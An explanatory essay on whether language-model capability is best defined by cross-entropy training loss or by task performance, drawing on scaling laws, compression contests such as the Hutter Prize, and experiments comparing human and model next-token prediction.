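# Defining AI capability by training loss and by the tasks a model can perform

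## Training loss, task scores and the two ways of defining capability

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. People who build and study these models mostly compare their capability using two measures: how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, and which tasks it can complete, such as writing software, solving mathematical problems or holding a conversation. On a modest view, these measures are evidence of capability, much as a school grade is evidence of what a pupil has learned. A bolder view defines capability as one of these measures, so that once a model has been measured, there is no further question about how intelligent it "really" is.

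### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Developers use different tokenizers, so the same sentence may be twelve tokens for one model and fifteen for another. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one.

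Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given this token a higher probability. It repeats this over a very large body of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

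Pretraining produces a base model. Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, which covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Text prediction is a natural measure for base models but an awkward one for post-trained models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only base models in its main comparison, because a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text, only responses to queries.

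### From probabilities to a loss

The usual score for prediction is the cross-entropy loss. For each token in a text, take the probability q that the model gave to the token that really came next, take minus its logarithm, and average over all n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(token i, given the tokens before it)

Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would score zero.

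Suppose the text is "Once upon a tree", split into four one-word tokens, and a model gives them the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.01 (invented numbers). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 4.61. They sum to 6.91, so the loss is 1.73 nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Two thirds of the total comes from "tree", where nearly any reader would have expected "time". Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. If the model had given "tree" a probability of one in ten thousand, that token alone would have added 9.2 to the sum.

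Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, expresses the same quantity in a form that is easier to interpret. Here it is about 5.6, so the model's average uncertainty was that of a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens.

Both figures depend on the tokenizer, which makes them treacherous for comparing models. Imagine a second model whose tokenizer cuts the phrase into eight pieces, and which gives the phrase as a whole exactly the same probability as before, one in a thousand. Its loss per token is half as large, 0.86 nats, and its perplexity is 2.4, though it has predicted nothing better. The remedy is to divide by the length of the text. One in a thousand is 9.97 bits, the phrase takes up 16 bytes, and both models score 0.62 bits per byte. Huang and colleagues use bits per character for the same reason. (This is also roughly the space a compression program would need if it used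 the model's probabilities, a link that carries much of the argument for taking loss seriously as a measure of intelligence.)

Loss also depends on the length of the preceding text, since more context makes the next token easier to guess. Huang and colleagues therefore use a window of 1,900 tokens for every model. The text should also be new to the model, because a model can lower its loss on familiar text by memorising it. The standard measure is validation loss, the loss on text that the developers kept out of training. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the training loss because they had more text than they needed and trained each model on each token only once.

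### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even an ideal predictor would not reach zero loss on ordinary text, because ordinary text is not fully predictable. If a sentence could continue in either of two ways with equal chance, a predictor that puts 0.5 on each has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, the lowest possible. A model that puts 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has an expected loss of 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is due to its inaccurate probabilities.

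In general, with p for the true distribution of the next token and q for the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty inherent in it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the expected loss is exactly the sum of these two terms for any model, and the entropy term depends only on the source of the data. This supports using the loss as a measure, because when two models predict the same text from the same context, any difference between their expected losses is a difference in how far their probabilities diverge from the true ones.

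The difficulty is that nobody has p. A book records one continuation of each sentence and keeps no record of the others that might have followed. Researchers therefore estimate the floor indirectly, by training many models and extrapolating. The formula most of them use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants fitted to the observed losses. The formula divides the loss into three parts. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible model with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample and stopping after one pass. As N and D grow, both extra terms shrink towards zero and leave only E, which is therefore called the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to over 400 models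 with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and got E = 1.69 nats per token, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula's practical success was a surprising recommendation. Gopher, an earlier model, had four times Chinchilla's parameters and about a fifth of its training text, at about the same cost in computation. Putting both into the fitted formula, with its constants unrounded, gives these predictions:

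| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

The smaller model should predict text better, and it also did better on a wide range of tasks in tests by Hoffmann and colleagues.

E is a constant in a fitted curve, and several things other than the text can change it, so it is not necessarily a measurement of the entropy of human language. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), on models that generate particle-physics data token by token, likewise uses a fitted floor as its estimate of H(p).

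The fitted constants are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the colour of each dot, then fitted the same formula again and got 1.82 for the floor, E. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, Chinchilla still comes out ahead of Gopher, but its distance above the floor drops from 0.23 to 0.16. Some uncertainty remains even with a better fitting program. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other settings of the constants that match the data about equally well, and found that they spread over wide regions. On one synthetic data set, two fits within 1% of the best possible were extrapolated far beyond the range of the data, and they differed by a factor of 75 on the computation needed to reach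 a given loss. Errors in E also affect the other constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six models of the Pythia family and found that leaving E out changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

The choice of formula matters even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. The Chinchilla formula put the loss floor at 0.22, while a more flexible formula called Farseer put it at 0.0000008, which is effectively zero. The paper defends the near-zero figure on the grounds that almost any sequence of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite collection, so the next token within that collection is fully determined. This is true within the collection but a poor guide to text outside it, where the next token may be just as uncertain as before. The study measured its own losses on separate, unpublished code.

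The reported loss floor, E, can also vary with the kind of model. Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage over several steps, while ordinary models predict tokens from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes E as the entropy of the true process behind the data, but reports a higher E for diffusion models. Both cannot be right for the same text, because its entropy does not depend on the model predicting it. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since diffusion models usually train on an upper bound for the loss rather than the loss itself. The floor also depends on context length. For a model that uses n preceding tokens, the floor is the entropy of the next token given those n, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that this can only fall or stay level as n grows.

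Uncertainty about the floor hardly affects the ranking of models, because subtracting the same constant from every loss preserves their order. It has a much larger effect on estimates of how much better one model is than another. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives losses of 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, two recent base models, with 512 bytes of context. If the floor is 0.593, the paper's working estimate from extrapolation, the DeepSeek model is about twice as far from perfect prediction as the Kimi model. The paper also considers the assumption that Kimi's own loss is the floor, in which case Kimi's distance is zero and the ratio is undefined. "Twice as capable" therefore has no settled meaning on this scale.

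### What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions at school, university and professional level, and the score is the share answered correctly. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

Training loss measures how much probability a model gives to each next word in a text written by someone else, with the true preceding words supplied at every step. In a benchmark, the model typically picks or writes an answer, and a rule marks it right or wrong, usually without regard to the probabilities behind it. A model may therefore raise the probability of a correct option from 0.01 to 0.3, which greatly reduces the loss, and score exactly as before because a wrong option still has 0.4. Conversely, one wrong digit in a long calculation barely changes the average loss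 over a page of working, but it can ruin the final answer. When the model writes the working itself, it must also continue from its own mistake.

Some measurements combine elements of both definitions. Small models often get almost nothing right on GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) or HumanEval (short programming tasks), so their scores are little help in telling which model is better. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) instead gives the model the question with the correct answer and computes the bits per byte of the answer. This is still a loss, although it uses benchmark material, because the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

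A benchmark score is also a stand-in for a wider range of performance, because a benchmark includes only a sample of the tasks that people care about. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. It finds that a model that ranks higher on one does not reliably rank higher on the other.

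### Definition and proxy

The bold reading can now take an exact form, or rather two.

The **loss definition** measures a model's capability solely by its loss on a fixed body of text at a fixed context length, with lower loss meaning greater capability. The definition has to specify the text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that changing the validation text can reverse which training data looks better, so without a specified text, there may be no single answer to which model has the lower loss.

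The **task definition** specifies a range of tasks, a rule of success for each, and conditions such as time, tools and number of attempts. A model's capability is the set of tasks it can perform under those conditions. One model is at least as capable as another if it can do everything the other can. Often each model can do something the other can't, such as solve geometry problems or translate Finnish. The task definition then doesn't rank them, whereas the loss definition always does. Ranking them by tasks requires deciding how much weight each task gets, which every benchmark average does implicitly.

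The weaker claim is that loss, or a task score, is a **proxy** for capability, meaning that it tracks capability but is distinct from it. A proxy claim can turn out to be false, whereas a definition fails by being useless or by departing from what anyone means by "capability".

A counterexample can show whether someone treats loss as a proxy for capability or as its definition. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same validation loss can differ in how well they perform tasks. Someone who treats loss as a proxy will conclude that the measure is flawed and try to improve it, as the paper does by giving some tokens more weight than others. Someone who defines capability by loss has to reply that the models are equally capable and differ only in what they can do. That reply is consistent but sounds very odd, which is some evidence that the ordinary meaning of "capability"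 is closer to task performance than to loss.

By this test, nearly all researchers who rely on loss are making the proxy claim. *Capability Salience Vector* states that loss "serves as an indicator of model capability". *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses validation loss "as a proxy for model quality" but adds that it may not reflect quality perfectly. It chooses its training methods by loss and only then runs benchmarks, as an independent check. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) speculates that "most model capabilities are monotonic functions of loss", meaning that they only improve as the loss falls. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that "models of the same perplexity obtain the same capabilities" when the training data is the same. They call this result remarkable and credit it to experiments, which would make little sense if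 they defined capability as loss, because the sentence would then be true by definition.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) comes nearer to defining capability by loss. It defines an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The abilities themselves are still things like answering questions correctly, so this is a definition of emergence and not of capability.

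Other papers state the task definition more openly. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) opens with the sentence "Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks." A system can have a disposition that no test has yet brought out, so on this definition, past scores are evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) follows a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, grading intelligence by how well an agent performs and how varied its tasks are, and acknowledges that variety is hard to evaluate in practice.

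Huang and colleagues show how easily the claims can be confused. They report that some earlier researchers thought compression and intelligence "fundamentally equivalent", and their own paper's title suggests something similar. But they measured the loss of 31 public models, in bits per character, and the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks, which they call a "surrogate" for intelligence. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of three areas (knowledge, coding and mathematics). For base models like those, this is strong evidence that loss is a good proxy for benchmark scores.

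A correlation between training loss and task scores is not yet evidence that either one is intelligence, because intelligence enters the comparison only through the scores used as a surrogate for it. More computation and more data tend to improve both loss and scores, so the two would move together even if intelligence were something else that neither captures well. The stronger conclusion needs a different kind of argument, for instance that nothing could predict text so well without being intelligent, or that the word "intelligent" means nothing beyond what a system can do.

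## The argument that predicting text better takes more intelligence

Well before large language models existed, people who wrote file compressors developed the idea that good prediction requires intelligence. A predictor and a compressor are nearly the same program, so a contest to compress a text file is also a contest to predict the text.

### How a predictor shrinks a file

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses a model's probabilities to encode text as a short file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the actual first token's share, divides that among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. More probable text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer binary digits to specify.

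Here is "Once upon a tree" again, with the same invented probabilities. Each token's place within its interval depends on the encoder's vocabulary order, which is also invented.

| Token | Probability | Interval that remains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| upon | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 2.00 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.375 to 0.475 | 0.32 |
| tree | 0.01 | 0.435 to 0.436 | 6.64 |

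The eleven digits 01101111011 specify a range inside the last interval, so they can serve as the compressed text. To recover the phrase, a decoder runs the same model, finds that the number falls in the half assigned to "Once", writes "Once", and repeats this for the next token.

Encoding each token takes minus log2 of its probability in bits, which adds up to the 9.97 bits found earlier. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that rounding adds less than two bits to the whole text, however long it is. The total is therefore almost exactly the loss in bits per token times the number of tokens, so a model with a lower loss on a text compresses it into a smaller file.

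A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a symbol to a file makes the compressed version k bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 2^−k. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip, a common compression program, fill in the missing right half of photographs. Both gzip's and Chinchilla's results were incoherent, but gzip's were much noisier.

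### Compression as a test of intelligence

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, proposed compression as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. His argument, as Mahoney sets it out in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, supposes a machine that can compute P(s), the probability that a person would write any given string s. For a question q and an answer a, it can then compute

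P(a given q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

and draw its answer from those probabilities. Its answers would follow the same distribution as a person's, so the judge would have nothing to go on. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that ideal compression is harder than passing the test. A machine can fool a judge who has a poor idea of how people answer by giving the answers that this judge expects. A compressor gains nothing from the judge's mistakes.

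In 2000, Marcus Hutter proved that an agent in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate does best by assuming that the shortest program consistent with all its observations produces the environment. Finding the shortest program that outputs some data is the ideal form of compression. No algorithm can do this in general, so real compressors only approximate it.

Hutter has funded a prize for better compression since 2006. The task is now to shrink enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, and each one percent improvement earns €5,000. The contest's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the motive: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." The record fell from 116.7 MB in 2019 to 110.8 MB in September 2024 and about 100.4 MB in July 2026.

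The prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, includes an exercise to show why understanding should help with compression. It removes twelve words from a Wikipedia paragraph about markup languages. Simple pattern matching can restore "HTML" and "XML" before "documents", because the same words appear earlier in the paragraph. Restoring "represented" takes some grammar, "two" takes the idea of counting, and "SGML", the first missing word, takes specialist knowledge. The exercise supports the argument, but it also shows how much a compressor can restore without understanding.

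A better prize entry is therefore not necessarily more intelligent. Fraser (2026) suggests in *The Hutter Prize* that someone could engineer a system heavily overfitted to enwik9. About a quarter of the file consists of tables, links and other formatting, so a one percent gain might come from compressing those parts better. According to the Hutter Prize page, however, the large gains will come from programs that learn rules from the data, and such programs would also work on other text. That is plausible for large gains, but the prize also pays for small ones.

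### Whether the size of the model counts

The prize scores each entry by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompressor. Without this rule, a contestant could submit an empty file and a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains enwik9 and prints it. Contestants therefore try to minimise L(M) + log2(1/P(X given M)), where L(M) is the length of the model M in bits and X is the data.

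Large language models perform very poorly under this rule. Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photograph patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Text, with the model's size added | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
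| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

At two bytes each, Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 GB. If they count toward the compressed size of a 1 GB file, the total is more than 400 times the size of gzip's output. The Hutter Prize counts size this way, and Gwern Branwen remarks in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that under the prize's literal objective GPT-5 would come out "stupider than a cat". Contestants therefore include almost nothing trained in advance. The pretrained network in *cmix-obias*, a prize entry from July 2026, takes up 23,002 bytes.

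The penalty for counting the parameters shrinks as the text grows. Chinchilla saves 24 bytes per hundred bytes of text compared with gzip, so on similar text the savings would equal the 140 GB its parameters take up after about 580 GB. At roughly four bytes per token, its 1.4 trillion training tokens come to several thousand gigabytes. If it compresses that text about as well as it does Wikipedia, the compressed text and the parameters together take up less space than the original text. Further gains require more text to offset the added parameters. Branwen calculates that an extra terabyte of parameters that saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after 800 terabytes of text.

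The compressor can also avoid storing the parameters. It starts with an untrained network, which a short program can describe, and predicts each piece of text before training on it. The decompressor repeats the same training as it recovers the text, so neither file has to contain the trained network. This method is fair but very slow for a large model.

The model's size has to count towards the score when the test file is public, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the file, but it can be ignored when the text is new to the model. Branwen proposes testing entrants on future Wikipedia edits, and validation loss also relies on the text being new to the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the total should strictly include the bits for the parameters, though they leave these out of the bits per character they report. The loss definition can leave them out too, since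 it concerns how well a model predicts, not how compactly it could be stored.

### The argument in premises

Compression gives the loss a concrete meaning, but a short file is no more obviously a sign of intelligence than a low loss is. The connection has to come from what good prediction requires. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A predictor can get some tokens in ordinary text right only by working something out.
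2. A model whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible must get those tokens right.
3. Such a model therefore has the abilities needed to work them out.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration of this argument. In his example, a model reads a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the murderer, and must predict the name. Sutskever argued that a model that reliably puts a high probability on the right name must have understood the plot. Similarly, a model must be able to do arithmetic to reliably predict the total at the end of a page of figures.

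In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen extended the idea to all of training and called it the "pretraining thesis". A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. Once the model learns which words tend to occur together, the loss drops below 3, and at around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. The remaining errors are about things like whether a character is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Fixing each kind of error lowers the loss very little. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", for example, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen, who puts human-level loss at about 0.7 bits, concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that most of what people call intelligence lies in the final small reductions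 toward that level.

He also admits that the argument alone never convinced him. He calls it "logically impeccable" but compares it to a magic trick. Plenty of algorithms can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. A sufficiently low loss might require intelligence, but reaching it might take more text than exists, or models might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns indefinitely. GPT-3 changed his mind. OpenAI's 2020 model was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. His confidence rests on that experiment, and the argument's premises need to be tested separately.

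### Getting the answer without working it out

The detective story is weaker support than it looks, because a model can predict the murderer's name without following the clues. With six suspects, a blind guess gives the murderer a probability of one in six. A model trained on many such novels can do better by giving the obvious suspect a lower probability, and if the training text included a plot summary, the model may have memorized the name.

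Arithmetic is a better example. Branwen grants that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is at first the easier way to lower the loss. But the network cannot store every sum that might turn up in text from the entire internet, so as the variety of sums grows, learning the general method becomes easier than memorising.

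Chinchilla's performance on images and sound is also evidence against pure memorisation. Its training text was mostly web pages and books, yet it compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC, which reduced the files to 58.5% and 30.3% of their original size. (The abstract of the paper by Delétang and colleagues gives better figures for Chinchilla than its table does, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The small model trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the same files. Chinchilla must have been picking up regularities within each short sample, although this is still far from the reasoning needed to solve a murder.

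The first premise is therefore credible if it is limited to new text and to problems that come in too many versions to store.

### How close is close enough

The second premise holds at the lowest possible loss, because the model's probabilities are then right even on the hard tokens. The guarantee weakens quickly as loss rises above that minimum. If hard tokens make up a fraction f of the text, and the model's loss is ε above the minimum, the excess on the hard tokens can average as much as ε/f. For example, if one token in ten thousand is hard and the model's loss is 0.1 nats above the minimum, the excess on hard tokens can average 1,000 nats, enough for the model to fail on them completely. Chinchilla's loss is even further above the minimum, by an estimated 0.16 or 0.23 nats, so the argument guarantees nothing about its abilities.

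The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, mainly objects that the next achievable reduction in loss may not make a model noticeably more intelligent. He accepts that more computation and data will keep lowering the loss, possibly all the way to the entropy of text. He also accepts that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to continue an advanced mathematics textbook or a debate among leading economists. The argument matters soon if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much computation, but it will never matter if that gain takes a hundred successive tenfold increases. The interesting abilities might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small for any practical test set to detect.

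Enthusiasts replied that it had already happened, because GPT-3 was plainly more capable than GPT-2. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30% reduction might bring. His comparison appears to mix units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity, which is in bits, while the formula behind 1.73 gives nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to a quarter. The two figures also come from different test texts. The smaller drop, if anything, makes the gain in ability per unit of loss look larger, but the comparison is a shaky basis for extrapolation.

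Nostalgebraist doubted that better text prediction was making models much more intelligent. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little. He expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and no smarter than GPT-2 in any real sense. He published the piece as an unfinished draft, and by then he no longer endorsed all of it. His forecast was wrong, since later models reason far better than GPT-2 did. His logical point still holds, because nobody could have derived those gains from what a perfect predictor must be able to do, and some of them came from post-training.

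The Turing test gives one way to interpret losses well above the floor. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, argues that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising how long a model survives in such a test. The argument assumes an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities and the model's. When the judge reads human text, the evidence that a person wrote it, and not the model, grows on average by the model's excess loss with every token. Odds of twenty to one take about 3 nats of evidence, so the judge needs about 13 tokens at an excess of 0.23 nats per token and about a thousand at 0.003.

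On this reading, every reduction in loss counts as progress, however far the model is from the lowest possible loss. But the progress is towards resembling human text, and a model could get closer to that by improving its punctuation. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, accepts this consequence and defines intelligence as producing samples that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish from the originals. Under this definition, compression is only a useful means of producing such samples.

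### "Only" predicting the next token

Other critics accept that the model predicts the hard tokens correctly but deny that this shows any ability. They argue that a language model only has statistics about which token tends to follow which, so nothing inside it counts as reasoning.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that calling a language model "only" a next-token predictor confuses the objective of training with what training produces. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing algebra is thinking about algebra. Likewise, training selects networks for how well they predict the next token, but does not specify how they do it. Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents the number of characters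 so far as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares quantities in effect by rotating such curves. This method of predicting the next token is nothing like looking it up in a table of which token follows which. Alexander adds that, on one influential theory, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, so people would "only" be predictors too.

The reply shows that a model's training objective does not rule out thinking, but it does not establish that a model does think. Keeping count of characters is a modest skill, and the same network may make other predictions by shallow association, so each case needs its own investigation. The reply is also an awkward defence of defining capability by loss, because if the mechanism inside the model is what matters, the loss is at best evidence about that mechanism.

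### Predicting people and imitating them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training a model to predict human writing does not limit it to the writers' intelligence, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page sees the product first and has to factorise it. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what their experiment showed, while a model has to predict the results. People also make mistakes without effort, but predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

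Mahoney gives an extreme example of this. Encrypting a billion zeros with the password "foobar" produces text that a very short program can generate, but that looks like random noise to anyone without the password. To reach the theoretical minimum loss on this text, a predictor would have to guess the password or break the cipher. Reaching the lowest possible loss on some text is therefore far beyond human ability, and probably beyond any realistic machine's.

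Critics of Yudkowsky accept that there is no ceiling but question how much follows from it. One imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a program that wins a third of its games has done no better than chance. So the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence about the ability of a system that does it imperfectly.

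The same critic suggests that models may get much of their ability by copying the reasoning steps that people write down. A simple test is to have a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, then have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story and predict from that. If the written reasoning gives better predictions, the model is relying on human methods, which work for it for the same reason they work for people. Such a model could become very useful long before it could factorise large numbers or predict a stranger's mistakes. It might also stay near the level of the people it copies for a long time, although the training loss would not limit it to that level.

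A chess model trained only on human games lowers its loss by predicting human moves, including the blunders, whereas a chess engine is built to win. Putting the words "White wins" before the list of moves may make the model play better if its training games named the winner first, but someone has to think of doing this. Nostalgebraist argues that, for text in general, much of the skill in predicting a writer lies in knowing which mistakes to reproduce. A model that predicts schoolchildren's homework very well will often give the wrong answer exactly where a pupil would. Those wrong answers count as capability under the loss definition but as mistakes on an arithmetic test.

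## Human beings measured by the same loss

People can predict text too, so if capability is defined by loss, they must have a place on the same scale as the models. They should rank above any model that is plainly less capable than they are. This is hard to check because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so researchers have had to infer people's probabilities from guesses and bets.

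### Guessing letters and betting on them

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used people's guesses to estimate the entropy of English. In the experiments in his *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a person sees a passage up to some point and guesses the next symbol, either one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess is right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 right on the first attempt and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

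Shannon saw that the list of guess numbers contains as much information as the passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses at every point, could recover the text from the numbers alone. A 5, for example, means that the twin's fifth guess is correct. The text therefore can't hold more information per letter than the numbers do. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100 and the second 7 times, with the other 13 spread over later guesses. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives the entropy of that distribution as 1.24 bits per letter, and a lower bound of 0.65 bits from a second formula applied to the same counts. Shannon's range was about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

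Only the upper figure, 1.24 bits, measures a person's performance. It is the loss a program would have on that text if it always gave 80% probability to the subject's first guess, 7% to the second, and so on. The lower figure, 0.65 bits, is the least entropy the text could have if the subject had ranked the letters perfectly, and nobody achieved that loss.

Fixed percentages also waste some of what the subject knows, since anyone is surer of the "u" after a "q" than of the first letter of a new sentence. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, let people express this by betting. At each step the subject divides some capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol comes back 27-fold, and the rest is lost. After n symbols,

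loss = log2 27 − (1/n) × log2(final capital / starting capital)

Someone who always spreads the money evenly never gains anything and has a loss of 4.75 bits. Cover and King estimated a loss of about 1.3 bits, which means the capital grows elevenfold with every letter. This loss is calculated exactly as a language model's is, with the share of money bet on each letter in place of the predicted probability. The method also avoids a defect of the guessing game, whose two bounds would not generally converge on the true entropy even if the game went on forever.

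### The disputed figure of 0.7 bits

In his essay on scaling, Branwen put the human level at about 0.7 bits per character, well below what Cover and King found. When a reader asked for the source, he said he had rounded down from published figures of 0.6 (the lower end of Shannon's range), 0.8 (an estimate of the theoretical limit), and upper bounds starting at 1.3. He thought such experiments underestimate people because the subjects had little practice and the texts were formal prose, without the riddles and complicated chains of cause and effect where human reasoning would help. The reader objected that published estimates ran as high as 2.28 bits, a range so wide that GPT-3 might already have beaten people.

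The figures 0.6 and 0.8 are estimates of how predictable English is, so using them as a human score assumes that people predict it almost perfectly. Branwen may still be right about what trained people could do on harder text.

The online discussion *Where is human level on text prediction* contains two views on whether GPT-3 predicts text as well as people do. One contributor converted GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token into bits, divided by four characters per token, and got 0.62 bits per character, which would put GPT-3 ahead of people. Another thought GPT-3 was still well short of them, arguing that it plainly lacked human-level logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world. If it nevertheless predicted as well as a person, this contributor reasoned, the pretraining thesis would be false, and a model could make up for missing common sense by knowing enough quotations and stock phrases.

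### A direct comparison on web text

A 2020 lecture slide listed a perplexity of 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to a study whose participants rated how human sentences sounded, rather than predicting text. The researchers in that study fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extrapolated far beyond the data. The two perplexities also came from different texts. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and revised their analysis in 2024 after peer review.

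In the first experiment, 60 people were paid $30 an hour to guess the most likely next token at each point in a random passage. They were staff and advisors of Redwood Research, the researchers' laboratory, or members of a Facebook group. After each guess, a website revealed the real token. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

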